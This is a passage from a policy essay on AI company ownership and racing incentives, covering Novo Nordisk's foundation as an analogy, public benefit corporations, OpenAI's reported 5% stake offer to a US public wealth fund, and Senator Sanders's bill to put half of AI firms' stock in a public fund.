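Ordinary investors who had lost 40% of their money would probably have demanded something similar, perhaps sooner, so the board dispute doesn't show that charities are more aggressive owners than they are. The refusal to sell in earlier decades is better evidence that foundation ownership can increase competition. A merger might have left the market with one fewer competitor, and perhaps without the drugs that Lilly later had to beat.

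The foundation's intervention hasn't restored Novo's lead. Jensen (2026) reported in *Lilly climbs, Novo falls as obesity drug battle intensifies* that Novo's shares fell in August 2026 after a research disappointment and weak sales of its Wegovy pill, while Lilly's injections again sold better than analysts expected. In BNN Bloomberg's *Novo CEO says obesity market won’t be winner-take-all battle with Lilly* (2026), Doustdar argues that no one company will take the whole market because patients will want different kinds of treatment. If he is right, a drug company loses less by coming second than an AI lab would in the race models.

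Other investors own nearly three-quarters of Novo's shares, and the foundation relies on dividends to pay for its grants, so Novo can't show what happens when a company stops seeking profit. It does show that replacing private owners with a charity in control may leave the pressure to compete in place. That result is harder to reconcile with the view that private control causes the AI race than with the view that profit-seeking does.

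There is no sign that the rivalry made Novo skimp on safety. Drug companies can't sell a new medicine until regulators accept its trial results, so they have to compete in other ways, such as cutting costs or buying a rival's research. AI companies have much more freedom to decide how thoroughly to test a product.

### Do public benefit corporations behave differently?

There is less evidence on public benefit corporations (PBCs), partly because Delaware created the form only in 2013. In *The Future or Fancy?* (2021), the law scholars Michael Dorff, James Hicks and Steven Davidoff Solomon found that profit-focused venture capital firms were investing in PBCs at significant rates. Those investors apparently didn't expect the form to cost them much.

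Some companies have ignored even the easiest duties. In *An Early Report on Benefit Reports* (2015), J. Haskell Murray examined benefit corporations in states that require them to publish a report on their social performance. Fewer than one in ten had done so.

Neither study measured whether the legal form changes how a company treats a profitable but risky product. Musk's xAI is a rough comparison. It released its first chatbot as a benefit corporation, and giving up that status in 2024 made no obvious difference to how hard it competed.

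### Could an AI company work this way?

Thomsen and colleagues warn that foundation ownership doesn't suit every company. It works best for one that has plenty of its own capital and can fund much of its growth from earnings. Novo could do that for decades, but OpenAI still has to raise money from investors.

Extra votes partly solve this problem by letting a charity keep formal control while others put in most of the money. Investors have accepted such terms at both OpenAI and Anthropic. But Eldar and Ørberg argue that voting control counts for less when a company depends on outside capital. Their main example is the OpenAI nonprofit's failed attempt to remove Altman in 2023. Novo's foundation, by contrast, got the board it wanted.

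The two charities also wanted different things. Novo's foundation wanted the company to recover faster, so other shareholders had little reason to withhold their money. A foundation that stopped an AI company from releasing its best model would be asking the other shareholders to accept a loss. The Danish studies don't examine such cases separately, so they offer little evidence on whether the foundation or the other shareholders would win.

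Eldar and Ørberg distinguish charities that own a company for its income from those that control one to make sure the business itself serves a social purpose. They think OpenAI's 2025 reorganisation moved its charity from the second group towards the first, where they also place Novo's foundation. If so, the OpenAI Foundation might one day press the company to catch up with a rival, as Novo's foundation did. The main obstacle would then be OpenAI's rule that directors must ignore shareholders' returns when they decide on safety.

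One recommendation for protecting a charity's mission is to keep its board independent of anyone with a financial interest in the company. That rule would keep investors such as Microsoft off the board, but the charity would still want dividends. Giving the votes to a body that receives no money, as Anthropic does, removes that interest too. That body's members would still have to keep the company in business, and a lab that can't pay for its own computing power needs investors who believe it can keep up with competitors.

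## OpenAI's offer of shares to a public wealth fund

In July 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had discussed giving the US government a 5% stake in the company for a public wealth fund. The gift would be voluntary, whereas a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders would take half the stock of the largest AI companies.

### A tax paid in shares

Five years earlier, Sam Altman proposed a much larger scheme, the American Equity Fund, in the essay *Moore's Law for Everything* (Altman, 2021). Each year, companies above a certain size would give the fund shares worth 2.5% of their market value, and landowners would pay it 2.5% of the value of their land, in dollars. Every adult citizen would get an annual payment of cash and shares.

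Altman thought this could give each adult about $13,500 a year within a decade. He assumed that American companies, then worth $50 trillion, and private land, then worth $30 trillion, would double in value, and that the tax would reduce the total by 15%, leaving $136 trillion. A 2.5% tax on that amount would raise $3.4 trillion, or $13,600 for each of 250 million adults.

Altman preferred shares to a tax on profits because companies can disguise profits, defer them or move them abroad. He also wanted citizens to hope for companies' success, as investors do. At a seminar published as GovAI's *Sam Altman and Bill Gale on Taxation Solutions for Advanced AI* (2022), he said that people who receive cash resent it when Amazon's founder gets richer, but people who own a share of Amazon are pleased. Hamilton Nolan fears that owning shares would change how citizens think in this way.

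Altman admitted that the tax would give companies a reason to pay money out to shareholders instead of reinvesting it, which would leave a lab with less to spend on competing. But he also wanted the tax to be much smaller than companies' average growth rate, so a fast-growing lab would still do better by reinvesting.

At the seminar, Altman said that it "matters hugely" who develops AI first, and that he spent about ten times as long thinking about that as about the economic questions. A tax on OpenAI's shares would not remove that reason to compete.

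### From a policy paper to a 5% stake

In April 2026 OpenAI published *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age*, a paper of policy ideas offered as "a starting point for discussion". One idea was a Public Wealth Fund that would invest in AI companies and the wider economy and could pay the returns directly to citizens. According to The Decoder, OpenAI did not explain how to finance the fund.

Sanders announced his bill on 2 June, and Altman met him privately soon afterwards (Cappelletti and Kim, 2026). On 5 June President Trump said the government might take stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. "You make them a partnership in this revolution," he told reporters (Lichtenberg, 2026). Altman had been pitching a government stake to officials well before Sanders announced the bill.

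The 5% figure became public on 2 July. According to Quartz (2026), OpenAI wanted Anthropic, Google and Meta each to put 5% of their stock into a government fund modelled on Alaska's. Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) cites a person familiar with the talks who called them very preliminary, and reports that a deal would probably require an act of Congress.

There is no public sign that any of the other three companies has agreed. When the news broke, none had indicated that it would take part, according to Tom's Hardware. Universal Asset Owners' *The State Buys In* cites a CNBC report that Anthropic and the administration had not discussed a stake. Axios cites a paper in which Anthropic backed a related idea, investment accounts for everyone, with priority for people whose jobs are exposed to AI. The government has no claim on Anthropic's own Public Benefit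 Fund.

OpenAI's offer doesn't seem to have progressed much. The British magazine Prospect still described it as a proposal in August, and in September campaigners at Not For Private Gain were still asking whose shares OpenAI would give. As far as is publicly known, OpenAI has transferred no stock and Congress has not authorised a fund to receive it.

### About $125 each, once

OpenAI's funding round in March 2026 valued it at $852 billion, so a 5% stake would be worth $42.6 billion, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has reportedly offered Washington a 5% stake worth $42.6bn* (2026). Divided among about 342 million US residents, that is roughly $125 each. If the fund kept the stake and paid out 5% of its value annually, each resident would get about $6 a year.

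The total would be larger if other companies also gave shares. In The Fulcrum's *Can a Sovereign Wealth Fund Secure America's Future?*, Steven Hill estimates that 5% of OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Anthropic, Nvidia and Meta would be worth around $800 billion. The table compares these stakes with Alaska's fund, which serves about 740,000 people.

| Fund | Value | Value per resident | Yearly payment per resident |
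|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of OpenAI at $852 billion | $42.6 billion | $125 | $6 |
| 5% of OpenAI at $1.25 trillion, the valuation it now seeks | $62.5 billion | $183 | $9 |
| 5% of six companies | About $800 billion | $2,340 | $117 |
| Alaska Permanent Fund | $78 billion | About $105,000 | About $1,000 |

The first three yearly payments are based on an assumed 5% payout, while the Alaska payment is roughly what the state actually pays. Most of the $800 billion would come from established businesses such as search, software and chips.

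Even $6 a year might be hard to pay at first. Lichtenberg cites internal OpenAI documents that project a $14 billion loss for 2026, so the company is unlikely to pay dividends soon. The fund would have to sell shares, which is difficult before OpenAI lists on a stock exchange.

The money would also do little for people who lost their jobs to AI. Prospect puts the total pay of US workers at almost $12 trillion in 2024. At that rate, OpenAI's entire gift would cover the country's wages for about a day and a third.

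The tax Altman proposed in 2021 would have given the public much more over time than the 2026 offer. The public's stake in each large company would have reached nearly 5% after two years, about the same as the offer, and about 22% after ten.

Payments this small also weaken Nolan's argument as it applies to OpenAI's offer. A person who gets $6 a year, or even $117, has little reason to put a company's profits ahead of their own job.

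### Alaska owned the oil first

Alaska created its Permanent Fund by constitutional amendment in 1976, after companies had found oil under state land. Because the state owned the oil, companies could extract it only with the state's permission and on its terms, which included paying for what they took. The state saved part of that money in the fund.

The US government doesn't own OpenAI's models. Without a new law, it can only accept what the company chooses to give, or buy shares at a price the company will accept. Alaska also keeps collecting money as companies pump more oil, whereas OpenAI would give its shares once. Hill describes Altman's plan as a fund that would sell everything within ten years and then close. That doesn't fit reports that OpenAI based the plan on Alaska's permanent fund, and OpenAI has not published terms that would show which account is right.

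Alaska's fund also invested its oil money broadly, so it doesn't depend on the share prices of a few oil companies. A fund of donated AI stock would be tied to its donors' share prices. The fund could gradually sell the stock and buy other assets, in line with the diversified fund in OpenAI's April paper. That would give the government less reason to protect AI companies, but citizens would miss later gains if those companies kept growing.

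### Why the labs would behave the same way

OpenAI has not said whether the government's shares would carry votes. Even if they did, a 5% stake would leave the same people in charge of both OpenAI and Anthropic, because the Foundation appoints OpenAI's directors and public investors can't outvote Anthropic's founders.

Giving shares to a public wealth fund would also leave financial incentives unchanged. Like the levy on profit after all costs, a shareholding gives the public the same proportion of every gain and every loss, so the profit-motive objection is correct in this case.

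The gift would also do little to deter investors. New investors could pay about 5% less for each share. That difference is small compared with the rise in OpenAI's valuation from $500 billion to $852 billion in the five months to March, which was partly due to the money it raised.

The existing owners might not share the cost equally. If OpenAI issued new shares for the government, every owner's stake would shrink in proportion, and the Foundation's would fall from 26% to 24.7%. If the Foundation supplied all the shares, its stake would fall to 21% and the other owners would lose nothing. The Foundation, a charity meant to benefit all of humanity, would then be paying for a fund that benefits Americans.

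### The government as shareholder and regulator

The US government also buys AI systems and influences when companies can release them. Tom's Hardware noted that news of the offer came days after the government delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6. Axios warned that owning shares would give the government a vested interest when deciding whether to limit the release of an OpenAI model.

A 5% stake in OpenAI is small for a government. If a delay cut OpenAI's value by 10%, the fund would lose about $4.3 billion, or $12 per resident. The federal government spends about $7 trillion a year, and its 21% tax on corporate profits already gives it a larger interest in companies' success. *OpenAI wants to give us 5% of its success*, a blog post that opposes the offer, concedes that such interests don't always prevent regulation. Britain earns tax revenue from fossil fuels but still promoted electric cars, and governments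 restrict smoking even though they tax cigarettes.

The government's stake in the chipmaker Intel is more worrying. In August 2025 the government converted grants into a 9.9% stake in the company, paying $8.9 billion at $20.47 a share, according to American Companies. Intel's shares had risen by nearly 400% by July 2026, Axios reports, which would make that stake worth over $40 billion.

Officials seem to have helped Intel. In the Council on Foreign Relations podcast *Why Washington Is Considering a Stake in OpenAI*, the economics writer Sebastian Mallaby cites a New York Times report that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick called technology leaders, including Elon Musk and Apple's Tim Cook, and urged them to use Intel's chips. Mallaby suspects that Altman wants the government to be OpenAI's "chief salesperson" too. A company with that kind of support could raise more money and spend it on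 competing with other AI companies.

Intel is only one case. The government wanted an American alternative to chips made in Taiwan, so it had reason to support Intel before it owned any shares. Officials might have made the same calls without the stake.

Prospect cites Norway as another warning, because the country still licenses oil and gas projects in the Arctic despite its environmental commitments. The example is weaker than it looks because Norway earns money directly from producing oil and gas, partly through a state-owned company, and would have that reason to keep drilling even if its wealth fund held no oil shares.

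Ownership could also lead the government to rescue a failing lab. Lichtenberg calls a stake in companies that lose so much money "a bailout in a blazer". If investors expected a rescue, they would charge less for the risk of failure, and labs could borrow and spend more.

### One lab's shares or every lab's

Whether the government has a financial interest in full testing depends on whether other companies match OpenAI's gift. In the earlier two-lab example, each lab expects 50 if both test their systems fully and 30 if both skip the tests. If only one skips them, it expects 80 and the other gets nothing.

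| What the labs do | Fund with 5% of lab A only | Fund with 5% of both labs |
|---|---|---|
| Both test | 2.5 | 5 |
| Only A skips tests | 4 | 4 |
| Both skip tests | 1.5 | 3 |

A fund that owns shares only in lab A does best when A skips the safety tests and its rival doesn't, while a fund that owns shares in both does best when both test. A government with shares in every lab would therefore have a financial reason to enforce a safety rule that no lab would adopt alone.

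So whether Google, Meta and Anthropic take part matters more for safety than you would expect from the amount of money involved. If they don't, the US government would own shares in OpenAI while regulating both it and its competitors. David Sherman, a strategist at the cloud network io.net, told Axios that the deal would give one company "a government stamp of approval".

Equal stakes in the American labs would still leave two problems. The fund would lose money from an accident only if the accident lowered the companies' value, so harm to the public would not affect its returns unless the companies had to pay for it. The fund would also own no Chinese labs, so it would gain when American labs beat them. Prospect suggests that Altman might hope for a ban on Chinese models.

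David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, fears that the government would gain too much power over the companies. He wrote that nationalising AI would speed up a "corporate-government fusion" and could end in a Chinese-style social credit system. Sacks was attacking Sanders's bill, and his objection is weaker against a 5% stake that carries no control. But Lutnick's calls about Intel show that officials don't need voting power to involve themselves in a company's business.

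### Reasons to take the shares anyway

A gift of shares requires no new tax or public spending. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI's structure is meant to avoid any cost to taxpayers. If Congress had to approve the gift, it would be considering a specific offer from a willing company, which is probably easier than agreeing on how to tax the whole industry.

Unlike a windfall clause or a profits tax, the gift would also give the public a claim before the company made a profit. If the government had received 5% of OpenAI in October 2025, the stake would have been worth $25 billion. OpenAI said it raised $122 billion in March, which would have diluted the stake to about 4.3%. At the $1.25 trillion valuation OpenAI now seeks, the stake would still be worth more than $50 billion. It could also lose value, but the public would have paid nothing for it.

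Shares are harder to take back than a promise, which is an advantage over most of the other voluntary schemes. Anthropic could drop its pledge to pause, and OpenAI could negotiate away its profit cap, but neither could recover stock that already belonged to someone else.

The tax economist William Gale argued at the GovAI seminar that people would be more likely to save shares than cash, so handing out shares might help people with no wealth build some over ten or twenty years. The shares would have to be worth far more than $125 per person to make much difference.

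Accepting the shares wouldn't legally prevent Congress from taxing or regulating AI companies, but it might make legislators less willing to do so, which could be the offer's main drawback. Cullen O'Keefe conceded that the windfall clause might have the same effect. Investors told Axios that OpenAI's offer looked like a publicity stunt, and Prospect speculated that Altman would consider 5% a bargain if it protected OpenAI from regulation that slowed it down.

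Congress could reduce the conflict of interest by giving the shares to independent managers, requiring them to diversify, and barring officials who regulate AI from any role in the fund. The government has no such arrangement for the stakes it already owns. Rebecca Patterson, Mallaby's co-host, counts 30 announced investments worth $26.7 billion, spread across several departments and agencies, with no single law covering them. A House bill would provide a legal framework for them. A lawsuit challenges the Intel stake on the grounds that the government needed permission from Congress to take it.

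## The Sanders bill to take half of AI companies' stock

On 18 June 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill that would put half the stock of the largest AI companies into a public wealth fund. OpenAI's offer of 5% would share money but leave the same people in charge, whereas Sanders's fund would also vote its shares and choose directors. He wants the fund to have a say over the pace of AI. "The American people must have the ability to slow it down," he said, according to his office's *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*.

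The bill has made no progress in Congress. BillTrack50's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (2026) lists one sponsor and one action, the bill's referral to the Senate Finance Committee on the day Sanders introduced it. Polcz and Bearer-Friend (2026), two law professors whose proposal Sanders took up, wrote in *An AI Tax Could Be the Great Equalizer America Needs* that the idea of public co-ownership "now commands bipartisan consensus". That may be true of the general idea, which President Trump and Sam Altman have both praised. But Munis (2026) reports in *Make AI work for ordinary people* that Altman told Sanders he couldn't support a 50% stake. The bill will lapse unless it passes before this Congress ends in January 2027.

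### A tax paid in new shares

Under the U.S. Senate bill *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, a company would pay the tax by issuing new shares until the government held half of every class of its stock. A company with 100 million shares would issue another 100 million and give them to the fund. It would pay no cash, but an investor who had owned 10% of the company would then own 5%. The OpenAI Foundation's stake in OpenAI would fall from 26% to 13%. A company that underpaid would owe 60% instead of 50%.

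Sanders calls this a one-time tax, but for each new share the company later sold to investors or gave to employees, it would have to give the fund another one.

Suppose a lab is worth $1 trillion, the public fund owns half, and the lab sells $20 billion of new shares to private investors to pay for a data centre. The new cash raises the lab's value to $1.02 trillion. The fund still owns half, now worth $510 billion, although it put in no money. The new investors own $20 billion, which leaves the earlier private owners with $490 billion, down from $500 billion. The earlier owners gain from the data centre only if it adds more than $40 billion to the lab's value.

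The matching rule makes a large difference to the race because it works more like a levy on the prize with no deduction for spending. In the earlier two-firm contest, such a levy halved what each firm spent. A single transfer of half the shares would work like a levy on profit after all costs, which leaves a company's best plan unchanged.

The rule wouldn't discourage labs from spending revenue or loans, because the fund would then bear half the cost. Labs would therefore have good reason to borrow more and sell fewer shares. Those that couldn't borrow enough would have to slow down.

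### Which companies would owe it

The tax would apply to any company with more than $200 million a year in gross receipts from AI. The bill counts receipts from AI data centres, the chips and other equipment that go into them, advanced robotics, and models trained with at least 10²⁵ computing operations. It would therefore cover Nvidia and the large cloud companies as well as the labs. Anthropic's revenue was more than $180 million a day in the third quarter of 2026, a rate that would pass the annual threshold within two days.

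Under the Sanders bill, a start-up with $199 million in AI sales would owe nothing, and one with $201 million would owe half its stock. The windfall clause avoids such a jump by using bands. The owners of a company just below the bill's threshold would gain from growing past it only if they expected the company to become more than twice as valuable. Some would stop growing or sell to a company that had already given up half its stock. In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, fewer competitors mean less speed and more safety, so this could make the race slower and safer, but it would also protect the largest companies from new rivals.

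A company that also did other kinds of business would have 90 days to split off its AI business, and only the separated AI company would owe the tax. After the split, that company couldn't invest in or lend to other kinds of business, share directors with them or form joint ventures with them. Companies with other businesses couldn't hold it either. The text doesn't specify how small a stake would be allowed. Read literally, the bill would make Amazon and Google sell shares in Anthropic worth about $420 billion at the November offer price, and make Microsoft give up its stake in OpenAI.

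Google could then no longer fund its AI unit with profits from search advertising. The unit would have to raise money from investors under the matching rule, borrow it or earn it. For a company like Google, the separation might slow AI spending more than losing half the stock would.

### Can the fund pay everyone $1,000?

Sanders's office estimates that the fund would be worth $7 trillion at current valuations and could pay more than $1,000 a year to everyone in America. The bill authorises spending 5% of the fund's average market value each year, less running costs. Five percent of $7 trillion is $350 billion, or about $1,023 for each of 342 million people.

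The $7 trillion is harder to check, because the office announced it without a breakdown. If half the stock is worth $7 trillion, the companies must be worth $14 trillion. Matt Bruenig of the People's Policy Project, a left-wing think tank that supports the bill, counts only "over $1 trillion" from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google's AI business, Gemini, if it were split off.

| What the fund owns half of | Value of the fund | Yearly payment per resident at 5% |
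|---|---|---|
| OpenAI ($852 billion) and Anthropic ($965 billion), as valued in June 2026 | $909 billion | $133 |
| OpenAI ($1.25 trillion) and Anthropic ($1.5 trillion), latest figures | $1.38 trillion | $201 |
| The same two companies and Nvidia at $5 trillion | $3.88 trillion | $567 |
| All covered companies, Sanders's estimate | $7 trillion | $1,023 |

Nearly half of the $7 trillion would therefore have to come from other chipmakers, robotics companies, and the AI and cloud businesses inside companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google. Those AI and cloud businesses have never traded separately, so nobody knows what they would sell for. The estimate is possible if the bill reaches as far as its text suggests. It also assumes share prices wouldn't fall when half the votes passed to a commission that could put other goals ahead of profit. If prices fell by 30%, the payment would be about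 $716.

The larger problem is cash. Sanders told reporters that the money would come from dividends and acknowledged that many AI firms aren't profitable, according to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026). For the fund to receive $350 billion in dividends on half the stock, the companies would have to pay out $700 billion in all, about three times Nvidia's profit over the past four quarters. Share buybacks, which many technology companies prefer to dividends, would bring the fund no cash unless it sold shares.

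The bill's text states only that no payment shall require a sale of shares, although Roll Call reports that the fund could not sell. Bearer-Friend and Polcz, in *What A Tax On AI Can Teach The Left*, published by the Law and Political Economy Project, expect the government to sell shares regularly and think it could do so without losing influence over the companies. It is doubtful that the government could keep that influence over time. If the fund sold 5% of its shares each year to pay for the cheques and the companies issued no new shares, it would lose its hold on half the votes with the first sale, and its stake would fall from 50% to about 30% in ten years.

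Congress would also have to approve the spending every year, and could use the money for health care, education or housing instead of cheques. When the Associated Press (2026) asked about a crash, Sanders said "we're not going to lose any money", since the public would have paid nothing for the shares. But if Congress were paying for housing out of the fund when share prices fell, it would have to cut the programme or find the money elsewhere.

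### Who would vote the shares

A seven-member Independent Commission for Democratic AI would run the fund from within the Treasury. The president would nominate its members, subject to Senate confirmation. Four would come from lists supplied by the Senate majority leader and three from lists supplied by the Speaker of the House. Five seats would be reserved, one each for people with backgrounds in labour, investment management, AI, privacy, and public safety or national security. No more than four members could come from one party, and the president could remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. Members couldn't own shares in the companies while in office, or take a job with them for five years after leaving.

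The commission would be less protected from political turnover than the Federal Reserve, America's central bank, to which Bearer-Friend and Polcz compare it. Federal Reserve governors serve staggered 14-year terms. The commissioners would serve five-year terms, and the bill does not stagger the first appointments, so all seven terms could end at about the same time. A party that held the White House and both houses of Congress could then choose the whole commission, though it would have to pick three members from outside the party.

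Sanders's summary of the bill, also titled *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, describes one of the seven members as having AI safety expertise. The bill's text is looser and requires only experience in the "development, deployment, or governance" of AI. A lab executive who had been out of the industry for two years would meet that requirement.

The commission would have to promote five goals, which don't include high returns: worker welfare, public safety, fair competition among AI companies, environmental sustainability and financial solvency. It would choose directors for each company's board, who could pursue these goals even against the company's financial interests, and nobody could sue them for doing so. This goes further than the balancing test for a public benefit corporation, because the fund's directors would have a duty to advance the five goals.

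### What the fund's directors could block

Senator Sanders promised the government "an equal representation on each company's board" in his New York Times article of 1 June, *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*. The bill instead requires the commission to elect as many directors as its shares entitle it to, a number that would vary with each company's voting rules.

At a company with one class of ordinary shares, such as Nvidia, the board candidates with the most votes normally win. Some private shareholders never vote, so a fund with exactly half the votes could probably elect the whole board, which could then replace the chief executive or order a pause.

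The labs differ because special classes of shares carry their control rights. The government would receive half of every class, so the fund would hold as many of OpenAI's Class N shares as the Foundation does. At Anthropic, it would hold one Class F share, as the founders do, and as many Class T shares as the trust. The fund and the existing holders could then deadlock over directors, and the bill doesn't specify whose choice would prevail.

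If the fund ended up with half the board seats, its directors could block anything that needed the board's approval, because a motion fails on a tied vote. That would probably include the annual budget and large contracts for computing power. As a shareholder, the fund could also block a merger. Sanders told reporters that the commission could stop decisions likely to cause widespread job losses.

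With only half the board's seats, though, the fund's directors couldn't order a pause. If managers can release a model without the board's approval, as Anthropic's listing documents may allow, a tied vote wouldn't stop them. To block a release, the fund's directors would first have to win a rule requiring that approval, perhaps by refusing to pass a budget without the rule.

The change could even weaken one safeguard. OpenAI's directors must now ignore shareholders' financial interests when they decide on safety. The fund's directors would have to serve five goals, including solvency.

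### Would the fund vote to slow down?

Nathan Sanders and Bruce Schneier, writing ten days before Senator Sanders published his bill, expected the fund's managers to put returns first, as American pension trustees do. The bill addresses much of this concern because the commission would have no duty to maximise returns. But the commissioners would still know that a fall in share prices meant smaller payments. A 10% fall would cost each resident about $100 a year, and voters would notice that loss sooner than they would notice that a disaster had been avoided.

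Even a fund run only to maximize the value of its shares would sometimes benefit from caution. It would own half of every large American lab, so it would do best when all of them ran their safety tests, like the fund in the earlier example that held shares in both labs.

Tests that prevent expensive accidents are the easiest to justify. Suppose an industry-wide delay would cut the companies' value by 10%, and a disaster would destroy it. A commission that looked only at share values would accept the delay if it reduced the risk of disaster from 15% to 5%, but not if it reduced the risk only to 10%. Under its public safety goal, the commission could also count the people harmed and accept the delay in both cases.

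But the bill also bars the commission from using its votes at competing companies in any way that "has the effect of coordinating" how they compete. This rule guards against a government cartel that raises prices. It could also bar the commission from voting for the same pause at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google's AI company, the decision that would do most to end the race. The commission might argue that it had judged each company separately and reached the same answer, but a lab that didn't want to pause would have good grounds to sue.

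The bill therefore does more than any scheme covered so far to address the claim that private ownership causes the race, but it also protects rivalry between the companies by law. "Fair competition" is one of the commission's goals. If rivalry is the main cause of the race, Congress would have to remove or narrow that protection before the fund could do much about it.

The need for cash might slow the labs in another way. A commission under pressure to send out cheques would have reason to vote for dividends, which would leave the labs less money for chips. But the commission would also have reason to want larger profits, so the overall effect is hard to predict.

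### The dispute on the left

Hamilton Nolan's fear that citizens would start to think like AI investors applies more strongly to this bill than to OpenAI's offer, because people would notice $1,000 but not $6. Nolan also thinks the fund is unnecessary. The federal government issues its own currency, so Congress could send everyone $1,000 without owning any stock, with inflation as the main limit. He thinks the fund would reduce inequality but weaken public resolve against AI's other dangers, including lost jobs and superintelligence. He would regulate the companies strictly and tax them heavily, with collective ownership as a smaller part of the package.

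Bearer-Friend and Polcz argue that a tax paid in shares would give the public votes in the company, while a cash tax would only raise revenue. They also prefer a compulsory tax to a voluntary deal between Altman and Trump. They expect such a deal would produce non-voting shares, and a later administration could undo it.

Nathan Sanders and Schneier suggest raising money by taxing the energy that data centres use, and gaining influence over AI separately, by having public institutions build their own models. They worry that a government with a large stake in AI companies would remove regulations and encourage the use of AI whether or not that use was responsible.

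Bruenig replies that critics of state ownership contradict each other. Some say the state will chase profits and neglect regulation, while others say it will impose too many rules because officials have no money at stake. He thinks the result depends on what officials want. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power company, makes substantial profits, while the US Postal Service loses money or breaks even while pursuing other aims.

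He also objects to the comparison with Norway's wealth fund, which spreads its money across many companies to earn a return. The Sanders bill would create something closer to partly state-owned companies, such as the oil producer Equinor, of which Norway owns 67%. That comparison is more accurate, but it isn't encouraging for anyone who hopes state ownership will slow an industry, because Norway controls Equinor and still licenses new drilling. Bruenig could fairly answer that Norwegian governments have wanted the oil.

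His positive argument is that an owner can act faster and more precisely than a regulator. The Trump administration, for example, used a special share in U.S. Steel to keep an Illinois plant open, without waiting years for a new law or rule. That is a real advantage with a technology that changes as quickly as AI. But a Congress willing to take half the industry's stock would surely also pass a safety law, and Nolan's approach would need fewer votes from people who dislike public ownership.

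### A bailout in advance?

Some socialists reject the bill because it takes too little. Blake (2026), writing for the World Socialist Web Site, calls the plan a framework for a future bailout, in which the state would be a "junior partner" with an overriding interest in propping up AI companies' valuations. Blake wants workers to take over the companies outright and run them as public utilities.

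Blake wrote before the bill's text came out. The text forbids using the fund's money to rescue an AI company, but it does not stop Congress from using other money. If every household received a payment that depended on AI share prices, a government would find it hard to let a large lab fail. Kimball (2026) makes a similar objection from the right in *Bernie Sanders wants the government to own AI companies*, arguing that the plan would give the government "incentives to make sure they never fail".

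If lenders expected the government to rescue labs, the bill's most effective restraint on the race would also be weaker. The matching rule would push labs towards borrowing, and lenders who expected a rescue would charge them lower interest.

"Junior partner" understates the power of a fund that could elect half a board or more. Blake's argument about what the state would want is stronger. A June executive order from Trump, which Sanders partly welcomed, commits the government to work with industry so that the best technology "is deployed rapidly" against threats to the country. A commission that shared that aim could use its directors to speed up the labs. One of its seven seats could go to a national security representative, and none of the five goals requires members to prefer a slower pace.

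### More power for the White House

The economist Dean Baker asks why progressives would want to give Trump more power over business. Bruenig, who quotes him, finds the argument baffling because Trump already pressures companies in which the government owns no stake. Bruenig cites the order that took Anthropic's Fable model offline in June.

That example also weakens the argument that the government needs the shares. If it can already withdraw a lab's best model in a day, ownership adds less than Bruenig suggests. Ownership would still give the government influence over decisions that regulators don't normally make, such as budgets, contracts and the choice of chief executive. Whether that is desirable depends on who appoints the commission.

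Americans had a similar argument in the 1930s, when the planners of Social Security considered investing its reserves in private companies, according to the Hoover Institution. Senator Arthur Vandenberg, a Republican who supported the pension scheme, feared that this would concentrate too much power in Washington, and some New Deal supporters agreed. Congress restricted the reserves to government bonds.

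Hoover's preferred model is Canada's national pension fund, which manages more than C$700 billion. A professional board, rather than politicians, chooses the fund's managers and sets its investment policy. Changing its governing law requires broad agreement between the federal government and the provinces, whereas Congress could rewrite the Sanders bill with an ordinary law. Copying the Canadian model would protect the AI fund from political pressure. But the Canadian fund exists to earn money for pensioners, so copying it would also remove the public goals that might lead the AI fund to slow a company down.

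### Investors, courts and foreign rivals

Free-market critics expect the bill to slow AI, which they see as a drawback. The American Action Forum warns that federal directors could deprive consumers of new products and slow "the current rapid pace of innovation". Reason's *Bernie Sanders Proposes AI Tax To Give Everyone $1,000 a Month* (2026; the headline should say "a year") argues that directors who voted against a company's financial interests would ruin the fund that depended on it. Nolan and Schneier instead fear that the public would become too attached to the companies' profits, and the bill's text permits either outcome.

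Hoover adds that AI, unlike oil, has value only if private firms keep investing in it. The matching rule supports this concern because it would double the gain new shareholders need from a project. People who want the labs to race less may welcome that, but the rule would apply equally to money for safety research and money for a larger model, and a lab short of cash might cut the safety research first.

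The Cato Institute (2026) objected on 2 June that Norway and Alaska built their funds from resources their governments already owned or controlled. Sanders answers that AI companies trained their models on books, art and conversations that belong to everyone, mostly without permission or payment. That argument supports some compensation but not any particular percentage, and it applies less well to chipmakers and robotics companies than to the labs.

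A court might also strike the tax down. According to a later article from the Cato Institute (2026), the law scholar Ilya Somin argues that taking half of a company's stock would probably violate the Fifth Amendment, which requires the government to pay for property it takes. Bearer-Friend and Polcz cite a 1929 Supreme Court decision that let Maryland collect a tax in oyster shells. The case supports their view that a tax needn't be in cash, but it doesn't settle whether a demand for half of a company's stock, including the voting rights, is still a tax.

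The Center Square quotes analysts who expect companies to move abroad. The bill includes rules for such moves. An American AI company taken over by a foreign one would still count as American for tax purposes if its old shareholders held more than half of the new company, or if its managers mostly stayed in the United States and it kept significant business there. An exception for companies with substantial business in their new home country may let some avoid these rules. The rules also do little to stop founders from starting their next company abroad.

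R Street's *The Sanders AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act Is a Death Sentence* argues that the bill would end American leadership in technology. It also points out that Sanders wants a moratorium on new data centres, which would be hard to combine with a $7 trillion fund. The moratorium would cut the value of Nvidia and the cloud companies, which would have to supply much of that money.

The fund would not cover Chinese labs, because Washington has no practical way to make them issue shares. If the fund held the American labs back, it would pause only one side of an international race. The danger depends on the size of the American lead. As in the Armstrong race model, labs with a comfortable lead could use part of it for testing. If the Chinese labs were close behind, commissioners responsible for public safety might decide that slowing down was the greater risk.

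## Publicly built and democratically controlled AI

The Sanders bill would leave private investors with half of each AI company. Some people on the left would rather have governments build AI, or take the decisions away from investors altogether. Their proposals also help test the profit-motive objection, because if profit causes the race, removing profit should end it.

### A public option

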